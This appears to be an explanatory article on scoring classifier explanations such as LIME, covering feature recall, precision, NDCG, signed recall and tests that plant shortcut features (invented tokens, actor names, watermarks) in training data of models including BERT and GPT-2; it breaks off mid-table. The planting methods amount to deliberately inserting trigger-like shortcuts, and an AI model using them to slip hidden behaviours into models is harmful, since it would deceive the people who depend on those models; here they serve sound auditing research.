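# Measuring the quality of a classifier's explanations: feature recall, trust in known-wrong outputs, and information transfer rate

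## What an explanation is scored on

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Engineers fit the model to thousands of labelled examples, and it often works well without anyone being able to say why a particular review got its label. The field of explainable AI tries to supply the reason. For measurement purposes, an explanation is whatever a researcher shows a person to account for one of the model's outputs. For text, this is usually a few highlighted words.

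Some researchers score an explanation by counting how many of the features the model used are among the highlighted words. Others measure whether people who see the explanation stop trusting outputs the experimenter knows are wrong, or how much information passes per second between the model and a person labelling the same texts. These tests measure different things, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

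In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) trained a neural network on part of a collection of 10,662 film-review excerpts, and it classifies about 81% of unseen reviews correctly. It labelled one review from the collection, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two," as positive, which a human reader might well dispute. A classifier's features are the properties of the input that it computes with. In the simplest models, they are the words themselves, present or absent. Many models instead use long lists of numbers that stand for words and mean nothing to a reader, so an explanation has to translate them back into words. A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output, and the highlighted words are those with the highest scores.

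### How LIME picks the words

The best-known way to get such a list is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025. LIME only has to feed text to the classifier and read off a probability, so it needs no access to the classifier's internals.

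LIME begins by perturbing the input. The review has ten distinct words, so LIME writes it as a row of ten ones, and changing a one to a zero deletes the matching word. "Sucks funny moment" and "much but has two" are two perturbed versions. LIME randomly chooses how many words to keep and then which ones. Ten words allow only 1,024 versions, but a review with a hundred distinct words allows about 10³⁰, so LIME has to sample. Ribeiro and colleagues drew 15,000 versions per explanation in their simulated tests.

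Next it queries the model. The classifier $f$ receives each perturbed version $z$ and returns $f(z)$, its probability that the text is positive.

A version that has lost eight words out of ten reveals less about the original review than one that has lost a single word, so LIME weights each sample by its closeness to the original $x$:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as distance increases. Deleting one word from the review gives a distance of about 0.05, and keeping only two words gives about 0.55. With an illustrative $\sigma$ of 0.5, the nine-word version has a weight of 0.99 and the two-word version 0.29.

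LIME then fits a simple model to these samples. It looks for word weights $w$ that make the following sum as small as possible, where $z'$ is the row of ones and zeros for version $z$:

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-w\cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

LIME gives at most $K$ words a nonzero weight. To choose them, it runs a lasso regression, which penalises large weights and so pushes most of them to zero, and keeps the $K$ words whose weights remain nonzero. It then re-estimates those weights by least squares.

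The last step is to show those $K$ words to a person. For the review above, "funny" and "moment" counted towards positive: their weights, together with a constant baseline in the fitted model, came to 1.04. "Sucks" was the one notable word on the other side, at −0.23. That leaves the review on the positive side, where the classifier had put it. (A probability cannot exceed 1, but a linear fit can, which is a fair reminder that the fit is an approximation.)

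Studies differ in what they show the person. Hase and Bansal showed five words with their weights, the baseline and the classifier's predicted output. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, coloured three words yellow and left out the weights and the prediction. These are different explanations even when the same LIME run produced them.

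The fitted weights describe the classifier only in the neighbourhood of one review. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even there, no faithful linear explanation may exist. Knab and colleagues list instability as another known problem. Because the sampling is random, a second run on the same review can produce different words. A score for LIME is therefore a score for LIME with a particular sample size, $K$ and way of showing the result.

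### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how well the highlighted words match what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the words look to a person, whether or not they are faithful. An explanation can also be scored on whether seeing the words helps someone do something, such as predict the model's output or catch its mistakes.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for routinely conflating faithfulness with plausibility, which they considered dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations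 as an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg also invented a case in which an explanation is useful but not faithful. A system highlights random content words in a review when the classifier is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the classifier labels 80 out of 100 reviews correctly. A user who notices the pattern accepts the label when words are highlighted, reverses it when punctuation is highlighted, and ends with all 100 labels correct. Judged by how much it helps a person, no explanation could do better. Yet the highlighting is only a very good confidence signal presented as an explanation, and its pattern has nothing to do with how the classifier reached any of its outputs.

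The case is extreme, as its inventors say. They argue more generally that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance, so better performance is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME's explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These are absurd reasons to classify a text as atheist, but they were informative, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A researcher who graded explanations by how sensible they look would have marked this one down for including the words that revealed the problem.

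Even tests of faithfulness alone can disagree. Two common tests delete words from the input. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the highlighted words remain (a small drop is good), and comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are removed (a large drop is good). Suppose "funny" and "moment" would each keep the review positive without the other. Highlighting "funny" alone then scores well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "moment" keeps the model's score high after "funny" is removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests, and a third called infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness is a common requirement that leaves important choices open, and that an evaluator has to justify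 those choices based on the setting. That seems right, and it means that a claim that an explanation is faithful is incomplete unless it names the test.

### Predicting the model

The most widely used test of whether an explanation helps a person is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output, usually with the help of an explanation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used the word more strictly, for a model so simple that a person could work through the whole calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. Hardly any modern classifier is that simple, and experimenters use the looser, predictive sense.

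*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two simulation tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what change to the input would alter it. Hase and Bansal made the counterfactual task easier to run by editing the input themselves and asking people to predict the model's new output. They edited the review to read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two," and the classifier still called it positive. Three of six responses were correct before people saw any explanation, and five of six were correct with explanations from LIME and one other method.

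In forward simulation, an explanation that includes the predicted probability, as LIME's can, reveals the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on reviews other than the ones they had seen explained. As a control, they also measured each person's accuracy before showing any explanations. On film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, so the result is compatible with a fair-sized benefit or with harm. On a table of personal data, where the model predicted income, the gain was 11 points, give or take 9. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict the change in accuracy. They gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods on text, 4.78 out of 7, but across methods an extra point of rating went with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

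A faithful explanation may also fail to help. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wiggly curves with a highlighted stretch and asked which of two classes an AI would assign. There was no real AI; the researchers had built the curves so that a peak or valley in a known place determined the class, which let them control exactly how much the highlighting overlapped with that place. When the overlap was complete, people predicted 69% of the classifications correctly, against 50% for guessing. At 85% overlap they predicted 62.5%, a difference too uncertain to count either way, and at 70% and 55% they were close to guessing. The group that saw complete overlap split into people who did very well and people who stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 could name the pattern that decided the class.

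Researchers disagree about whether simulatability belongs with faithfulness or with usefulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions a view that it is a special case of faithfulness, with a person or a language model doing the predicting, but itself uses simulatability to capture usefulness. Usefulness is the safer reading, given the random-highlighting case. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that a language model used in place of a person can bypass the explanation.

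### Where the three measures stand

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations of explanations by who takes part and how real the task is. Application-grounded evaluation tests whether an explanation improves the work of people doing their actual jobs, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and computes a proxy for quality.

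A proxy takes little effort to compute, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once human experiments had validated the kind of model involved. Most researchers have not waited for that validation. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 128 that reported a human study of any kind. A keyword search will miss some, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion that such studies are rare.

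Feature recall is a functionally grounded measure. It is the share of gold features that an explanation names, where gold features are those known in advance to determine the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against scoring faithfulness with labels that people provide, because people label what a model ought to use. This objection does not apply when the gold features come from the model's own structure, as in the test where LIME recovered more than 90% of them.

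In the test of trust in known-wrong outputs, people judge outputs that the experimenter knows are wrong but they do not. The false trust rate is the share of these outputs that they judge correct or accept. The test is human-grounded when it uses crowd workers and film reviews. It would be application-grounded with radiologists reading scans, and Doshi-Velez and Kim give better identification of errors as an example of a real end-task. A plausible explanation can do harm here, because it may persuade someone to accept a wrong output.

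The information transfer rate, measured in bits per second, is calculated from the labels that people give to a set of items, the model's predictions for the same items and the average response time. Schmidt and Biessmann proposed it for scoring explanations and measured it in a human-grounded test. Crowd workers labelled book descriptions and film reviews, with or without highlighted words, and never saw the model's predictions. The researchers point out that the rate could also be measured in the background while people audit a working system, which would bring it close to application-grounded evaluation.

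## How feature recall is computed

To compute feature recall, a researcher needs two lists of words for the same text: the gold features $G$ and the words $E$ that the explanation names. Recall is the number of words on both lists divided by the number of gold features:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|G\cap E|}{|G|}$$

A review might have 40 distinct words, four of which are gold features. If an explanation shows ten of those words, including three of the gold features, recall is three out of four, or 75%. The researcher repeats this for every text in a test set and reports the average.

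An explainer that picks 10 words at random from a text with 40 distinct words has a 25% chance of including any given gold feature, so its average recall is 25%. In general, the chance level is $K/d$, where $K$ is the number of words shown and $d$ is the number of distinct words in the text. The number of gold features affects only the spread of scores around that average. If the text in this example has four gold features, a random list misses all four 30% of the time and includes all four about once in 435 tries.

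Chance recall depends heavily on text length. Showing ten words out of 100 gives a chance level of 10%, and showing ten out of 20 gives 50%. The "Pretty much sucks" review has only ten distinct words, so every ten-word explanation of it would score 100%. Recall figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless $K$ and the texts are similar. The simplest safeguard is to run a random explainer on the same texts, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they tested LIME.

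### The test on small models

Obtaining the gold features is the hard part. Ribeiro and colleagues did it by choosing models small enough to inspect. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, used 1,600 of each to train models to tell positive from negative, and kept the other 400 of each for testing. One model was a sparse logistic regression, which gives most words a weight of zero, adds up the weights of the words in the review, and converts the sum into a probability. The other was a decision tree, which checks whether a certain word is present, uses the answer to choose the next word to check, and repeats this until it reaches a label. They trained both so that neither used more than ten features for any one review.

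Anyone can read the gold features directly from models like these. For the regression, they are the words in the review that have nonzero weights, and for the tree, they are the words it checks on the way to the label. However, a tree may label a review positive when "boring" is absent. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) points out that LIME's perturbed texts contain only words from the original, so its explanations cannot include absent words. A fair gold set for a tree therefore has to exclude them.

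LIME was compared with three other explainers, each of which could select up to ten words. The random explainer picks ten words at random. Parzen, an older method, approximates the classifier over the whole dataset with a smooth function and selects the ten words to which that function is most sensitive. The greedy explainer repeatedly deletes the remaining word that contributes most to the predicted class, until the prediction changes or it has deleted ten words.

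LIME's average recall was above 90% for both models on both sets of reviews. Parzen's was low, and the researchers thought this was probably because a classifier with so many dimensions is hard to approximate everywhere at once. Greedy deletion was about as good as Parzen on the logistic regression but substantially worse on the trees, where removing one word at a time often has no effect on the prediction.

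A small tree from *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* shows how that happens. Let $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ be 1 if a review contains "food", "about" and "everything" respectively, and 0 if not. The tree's output is

$$g = z_1 + (1-z_1)\,z_2\,z_3$$

The output is 1 if the review contains "food" or contains both "about" and "everything". Suppose a review of 40 distinct words contains all three. The tree checks for "food", finds it and stops, so "food" is the gold feature. But deleting "food" leaves the output at 1, because the review still contains "about" and "everything". Deleting any other single word also leaves it at 1, because the review still contains "food". The greedy explainer therefore finds that all 40 words contribute equally little, and chooses among them arbitrarily until it deletes one of these three. If it breaks ties at random, it will name "food" only about 56% of the time.

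LIME avoids this problem because it deletes many words at once. Many of its samples lack "about" or "everything", and in those the output depends on "food" alone. If each word has a 50% chance of staying and every sample counts equally, the best linear fit gives "food" a weight of 0.75, "about" and "everything" 0.25 each, and the other 37 words zero. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* derives LIME's actual weights for such trees and reports the same pattern, with more weight on words near the root of the tree and almost none on irrelevant words.

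### How easy the test was

For the internship report *How do you explain that?*, Maas (2020) reran the test using the original code. The classifiers could use at most ten of the words in a review, but on average the logistic regression used two or three and the trees used about 1.5. Each explainer could still name ten. Maas attributes the recall figures above 90% to this mismatch.

Maas then let the logistic regression use more words, an average of 9.5 per book review and 9.8 per DVD review. Every explainer's recall on that model fell, and Parzen's fell by more than 20% on the book reviews, but their order did not change. LIME's lead over Parzen on these reviews therefore seems less sensitive to the number of words the model uses than the 90% figure is. Maas did not change the trees, because a tree large enough to use ten words of each review would not resemble one that people would train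 in practice.

His rerun also included kitchen-product reviews, which do not appear in the 2016 results. On these reviews, Parzen had higher recall than LIME for the logistic regression. SHAP is a newer explainer that fits the same kind of linear model as LIME but weights the samples by a rule from game theory. It found every gold feature of the original logistic regressions, but LIME still had the highest recall on the trees. Recall depends on both the explainer and the model, so a ranking of explainers on one kind of model may not hold on another.

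One of Maas's results shows why the chance level is worth reporting. On artificial data with 50 features, some of them redundant combinations of others, Parzen's recall dropped below 15%. Ten features picked at random would have scored 20%, but readers have to work this out themselves because Maas excluded the random explainer from his comparison.

### Padding, order and sign

In the 40-word review, an explanation that names all four gold features and six irrelevant words has a recall of 100%. Recall would stay at 100% even if the six irrelevant words changed every time LIME ran. For Maas's trees, which had 1.5 gold features on average, at least eight of every ten words shown were typically irrelevant. A person who sees ten highlighted words cannot tell which two matter unless the weights are also shown.

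Precision, the share of named words that are gold features, does reflect padding. Here it is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Maas correctly explains that the original test left precision out because an explainer that must name ten words cannot reach 100% when the model uses fewer than ten. That seems a better reason to drop the ten-word requirement than to ignore padding.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, their harmonic mean:

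$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,|G\cap E|}{|G|+|E|}$$

The ten-word explanation has an F1 of 57%. A three-word explanation made up entirely of gold features has a recall of only 75% but an F1 of 86%. Ranking the shorter explanation higher seems right, since it omits six irrelevant words and only one gold feature.

Precision and F1 help only if explainers can choose how many words to show. When every explainer names exactly ten words, precision, recall and F1 all increase with the number of gold features found, so they rank the explainers in the same order on any one review. The greedy explainer could stop early, but this did not improve its recall. Every gold feature it had not reached lowered its score, while the others could keep adding words without a penalty.

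Recall is also the same whether the gold features come first or last in the explanation. Maas proposed correcting this with normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score that engineers use to judge search results. In its basic form, a gold feature at rank $i$ adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ points, and NDCG is the total divided by the highest possible total. Four gold features in the top four places total 2.56 points, the maximum, so NDCG is 100%. In places seven to ten they total 1.24 points, so NDCG is 48%.

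Maas's own version is harsher. It cuts the explanation and the gold set to the length of the shorter one, so an explanation with its gold features in places seven to ten would score zero. It then multiplies the result by recall. On the loosened logistic regressions, LIME and Parzen scored below 80% and SHAP scored at least 90%. On the trees, no explainer scored above 73%. The tree scores are hard to interpret because a tree has no weights that give the true order of its features, as a logistic regression does. Maas had to use each word's importance in the whole tree, which he concedes may differ from its importance for a particular review.

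Feature recall ignores the direction of each word's effect, so an explanation that presents "dull" as evidence for a positive label still gets full credit for naming it. According to the documentation of ELI5, a software library with its own version of LIME, changing the size of the neighbourhood can produce opposite explanations. Opposite explanations that name the same words have the same recall. Signed recall fixes this by counting a gold feature only when the explanation also gives the right direction. If an explanation names all four gold features but gets the direction of two wrong, its signed recall is 50%. The right direction in a logistic regression is the sign of the word's weight, but in a tree a word can count towards positive in one branch and towards negative in another, so the researcher has to determine the direction separately for each review.

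The table gives all these scores for the 40-word review with four gold features. The last row is the average for ten random words with random signs.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | F1 | NDCG | Signed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten words, gold features in places 1–4 | 100% | 40% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten words, gold features in places 7–10 | 100% | 40% | 57% | 48% | 100% |
| Ten words, gold features in places 1–4, two signs wrong | 100% | 40% | 57% | 100% | 50% |
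| Three words, all gold features | 75% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 75% |
| Ten random words, random signs | 25% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 12.5% |

### The size of the weights

None of the scores in the table depends directly on the size of the weights, but a researcher can check the weights by deleting words and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. *LIME*, a web introduction to the method by its inventors, gives the example of a classifier that assigns a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME gives "Host" a weight of 0.14 and "NNTP" a weight of 0.12, so deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The classifier's new output is close to that.

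The explanation fails the same check for the tree with "food", "about" and "everything". The linear fit gives "food" a weight of 0.75, so deleting "food" from the review should lower the output by 0.75, but the other two words keep the output unchanged. The explanation still scores 100% on recall, NDCG and signed recall, because it includes the gold feature, ranks it first and gives it the correct sign.

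A score that includes the weights is hard to design. Maas tried one that removes the features one at a time and correlates their weights with the model's resulting probabilities, but concluded that it was unfit for use. SHAP averaged above 75% and LIME somewhere between −14% and 12%, but many of the individual scores were close to +1 or −1. The explainers had to list ten features and gave the filler features tiny weights, and differences that small can swing a correlation from one extreme to the other. With only two features, the correlation is always exactly +1 or −1.

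LIME can also report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that its linear fit accounts for, but this score can be misleading. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) tested LIME on a decision tree that uses ten measurements of the writing to identify which of twelve copyists wrote a passage of a twelfth-century Bible. With the original measurements, LIME gave its top ranks to all the features that the tree used to recognise one of the copyists. When the researchers altered some features at random, including one that the tree relied on, LIME's $R^2$ still gave a misleadingly good impression.

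### Models that need no explainer

Better scoring cannot remove the bias in the choice of models. A logistic regression adds up word weights and then turns the total into a probability, and LIME explains it by fitting a sum of word weights. Deleting a word with zero weight never changes the output, and deleting a word with a positive weight always lowers it, whichever other words are missing. This makes logistic regression about as easy as a model can be for a linear explainer. High recall on it is a useful check that the software works, but it is weak evidence about classifiers in which the effect of one word depends on the others. The trees are the more informative half of the test, and LIME did well on them, though it could list ten features and had only one or two gold features to find.

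*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) distinguishes explanations that come from the predicting model itself, such as the weights of a linear regression, from those that require a second model, such as LIME's. Ribeiro and colleagues could compute recall only because the two models they tested provide the first kind of explanation. Elsewhere in their paper, they used a random forest of 1,000 trees built on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), which they described as impossible to interpret without a technique like LIME. The recall test did not include this model because nobody could say what its gold features were.

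High recall on readable models is evidence about other models only if LIME behaves similarly on both. Knab and colleagues give reason to doubt this, citing several studies in which LIME's linear model failed to capture the original model's behaviour.

Gold sets may not work for larger models. After Maas loosened the logistic regression, it used more than 50 words in some reviews. A ten-word explanation of those reviews could have a recall of at most 20%, so he kept only the ten most important words as gold features. He chose ten to match the length of the explanations, and nothing in the model corresponds to that cut-off. A neural network that draws a little on every word in a review would require the same arbitrary choice, but it has no list of weights to show which words to keep.

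## Feature recall when the model is opaque

A neural network has no readable list of the features behind an output, but a researcher can choose one of those features in advance by planting a feature that determines the label in the training data. After training the network and confirming that it relies on the planted feature, the researcher can treat that feature as a gold feature and check whether explanations name it.

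### Planting words in reviews

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this for text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by adding two invented tokens, #0 and #1, to the vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word, as the network reads it). In the simplest version, any text with #0 has label 0 and any text with #1 has label 1. An existing word can serve as the planted feature only if no text in the data contradicts the rule, a problem that invented tokens avoid.

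To build the training data, they copied random texts from a real collection, inserted the tokens at random positions, and labeled each copy according to its inserted tokens, regardless of what the text said. The synthetic texts made each collection 20% larger. Two harder rules need two tokens. In one, #0 or #1 determines the label only if a third token is also present. In the other, the order of #0 and #1 determines the label. Under these rules, a strange token could reveal that a text is synthetic, so as a control they also inserted single tokens into some of the ordinary texts and left those labels unchanged.

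They then trained one network on the original data and another of the same design on the mixed data. On unmodified test texts, planting lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the second network was still a normal classifier with one extra rule.

The most important control is a test set in which every text contains a planted feature that determines its label. Networks trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while those trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly. The rest of the text does not predict the label, so only the planted feature can explain the difference.

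Each explainer then ranked the words of every text. If the rule used $k$ tokens, the score was the fraction of those tokens that appeared among the top $k$ words. Precision equals recall when an explanation names as many words as there are gold features, so an explainer cannot raise its score by naming extra words. Chance scores are also low, at about 5% for one token in a 20-word review and 0.5% in a 200-word one.

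The table gives the range of scores over three datasets (short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity). An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in sequence, and BERT is a transformer that Google pretrained on a large body of text. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each number that represents a word.

| Explainer | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
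|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 100% | 66–85% | 98–100% | 59–88% |
| Gradient, length | 37–100% | 50–56% | 99% | 87–100% |
| Gradient, mean | 25–59% | 20–60% | 39–44% | 34–46% |
| Gradient times input | 100% | 35–92% | 29–59% | 31–58% |

Gradient times input always found a single planted token in the LSTM but usually missed it in BERT. The length of the gradient was the best choice for BERT, though some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. Averaging the same gradient instead of taking its length missed more than half of the planted tokens. LIME did fairly well everywhere, but its results depended on its settings. On long reviews with an ordered pair, it scored 44% on BERT with 100 samples and 70% with 1,000. Bastings and colleagues ran each configuration once, so small gaps between scores mean little, but most of these gaps are large.

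A score near 50% on a two-token rule often means that the explainer found one token and missed the other. The researchers therefore also counted how many words down the ranking a reader must go to find both. On the toxicity data, two versions of the gradient had similar scores for ordered pairs in the LSTM, 56% and 60%, but a reader had to go down 13 words on average with the first and 21 with the second.

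### Scrambling the labels of images

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found another way to force a network to use a planted feature. They kept each original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then altered the images to match the new labels. With two classes, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy no higher than the larger of $r$ and $1-r$. If $r$ is 0.7, a network that reliably gets 95% right must use the alteration for some of its answers. If $r$ is 0.5, only the alteration gives any information about the new label.

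The experiment used photographs of easily confused bird species and altered one class by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, adding noise, or stamping a watermark on it. Of 100 networks trained with $r$ at 0.5, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all the attribution for these networks should fall within the altered area, but none of the five explainers achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside an area that covered 40% of the image. Random attribution would have placed 40% there.

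A network can also label a photograph negative because the watermark is missing. Zhou and colleagues therefore also counted the area where the watermark would have been as a gold feature in unmarked photographs. Explainers often did worse on unmarked photographs. LIME can test the effect of hiding a watermark but not of adding one.

The same scrambling works on text. In a set of beer reviews, every "a", "an" and "the" was changed to "the" if the new label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. Some researchers treat a network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, as an explanation. The label depended only on the articles, but they received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Networks that first select a few words and classify from those alone did much better, and all but one selected articles almost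 perfectly. But when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, some of these networks selected those articles too.

### Fainter plants and a missing control

Invented tokens that always reveal the label are an extreme case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead planted actors' names in film reviews, with one name in positive reviews and another in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews, and only about 0.3% of its training reviews contained the planted names. It labelled 70% of negative reviews correctly with their original names, but only 33% when they contained the actor planted in positive reviews. When planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier mislabelled every review containing the actor associated with the opposite label.

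At 0.3%, the classifier uses both the name and the rest of the review, so a faithful ranking need not put the name first. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore scored each review twice, once with the planted name and once with a random name, and measured how well the attribution to the name separated the two versions. This also checks whether an explainer picks out names in general. LIME separated the versions about as well as a new method built from the network's attention heads, and both did better than Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The new method left a wider gap between planted and random names, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off without knowing which names were planted.

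In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on some of the earlier successes with images. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first set clearly relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on images of the same kind and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

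The researchers then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three conditions. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while the watermark's connection to the label in training accounted for at most 3%. The highlighting resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network at all. A researcher who tested only the first condition would have reported excellent recall.

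Highlighting the watermark was not entirely wrong even for the networks trained without watermarks, because it did affect their outputs. They did slightly worse when half of the test images had a watermark than when none did (an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90). But an explainer is a poor guide to shortcuts if it gives much the same picture for a network that relies on a watermark as for one that is merely disturbed by it. Every planted-feature test should therefore run the explainers on a control network too. Bastings and colleagues had trained a control network, and used it to check accuracy.

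### Gold features from the data or from the network

Many recent benchmarks generate all their data from a known rule instead of planting a shortcut in real data. *Feature recall* against that rule is reliable only if the network learned the rule, because a network can get the right answers without using the rule's features. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish features responsible for the label in the data from features that influence the network's prediction.

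*AGOP-IxG* (2026) takes its gold values from the data. Each of its synthetic tables has 20 features, most of them noise, and the formula that generates the labels gives the true importance of the others. It scores explainers only on examples that the network classified correctly, which makes it more likely, but does not prove, that the network uses the same formula. *XAI-Units* (2025) takes a stricter view: gold values from synthetic data are trustworthy only with handcrafted models, because different models can fit the same data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures and treats the shape as gold, since the background does not indicate the class. That seems reasonable, though a network might recognise a triangle from only one corner.

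*GECOBench* (2024) uses the gap between data and network to measure the effect of pretraining. Its sentences come in male, female and non-binary versions, and the words that separate the classes are known and balanced. If explanations of a pretrained network still differ by gender, the paper attributes the difference to pretraining.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take their gold values from the network. In one test, it classifies silhouettes of artificial birds, and the importance of a wing is the drop in the network's output when the wing disappears:

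$$g_j = f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

Here $S_j$ is the body part and $x\setminus S_j$ is the same bird without it. Deleting part of a normal photograph gives the network an image unlike any it was trained on. To avoid this, the training set for these birds includes some with missing parts.

Of six explainers, LIME was the best at separating important locations from unimportant ones, scoring 0.93 where random guessing scores 0.5. It was the worst at dividing the importance correctly among locations, scoring 0.29 out of 1. It found the bird but not the parts that mattered. Plain recall has the same weakness with word weights.

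The gradient scored 0.98 for dividing importance among a table's three features, and LIME scored lowest, at 0.56. This comparison favors the gradient because the gold value is the change in output when a feature falls by one hundredth of its range, and the gradient is by definition the response to a very small change. LIME replaced features with zero, so a benchmark based on zeroing features might well have ranked the methods differently.

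Absent content remains hard to detect in the newest work. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used pairs of texts that differ only in a piece of inserted or deleted sentiment. It explained GPT-2's output by features inside the network, extracted with a second network called a sparse autoencoder, instead of by words. Attribution located inserted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.79 and deleted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.52, about the same as guessing.

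### What counts as important

When two features are each enough to determine the label, a network may rely on either one. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built image data and trained networks for which some features should matter more than others. Zhou and colleagues object that if a foreground object correlates with the background label, a network can still rely on the background alone. They also tested a 2020 dataset in which every dog and bird had a background that matched its class. Its creators had treated the background as the ground truth for which feature mattered, because a network could classify well from it. Zhou and colleagues found that a network could also classify well from the animal alone.

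An explanation that names only the background then has a recall of either 100% or 50%, depending on a choice that no experiment can settle. The cleanest remedy is to scramble the labels until one feature is useless. If both stay useful, a researcher can divide the credit between them with Shapley values, the rule from game theory that SHAP is based on.

Suppose each original label is kept with probability 0.8 and a watermark matches the new labels perfectly. A network gets 50% right with neither the bird's features nor the watermark, 80% with the bird's features alone, and 100% with the watermark, whether or not it also uses the bird's features. The watermark adds 50 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, an average of 35. The bird's features add 30 points if they are added first and nothing if they are added second, an average of 15. The watermark should therefore get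 70% of the credit, or more if the network uses the bird's features less well. When Zhou and colleagues varied the probability of keeping a label, SHAP followed the expected pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations, although it is meant to approximate Shapley values.

A harder dispute concerns suppressor variables, which improve a prediction although they are unrelated to the label. The standard example goes back to Haufe and colleagues in 2014, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse it in detail. The label $z$ is either +1 or −1. Feature $x_1$ is the label plus some noise $\eta$, and feature $x_2$ is the noise alone:

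$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

A microphone that picks up a voice and a fan, next to one that picks up only the fan, would behave like this. If the noise is also +1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four equally likely cases:

| Label $z$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
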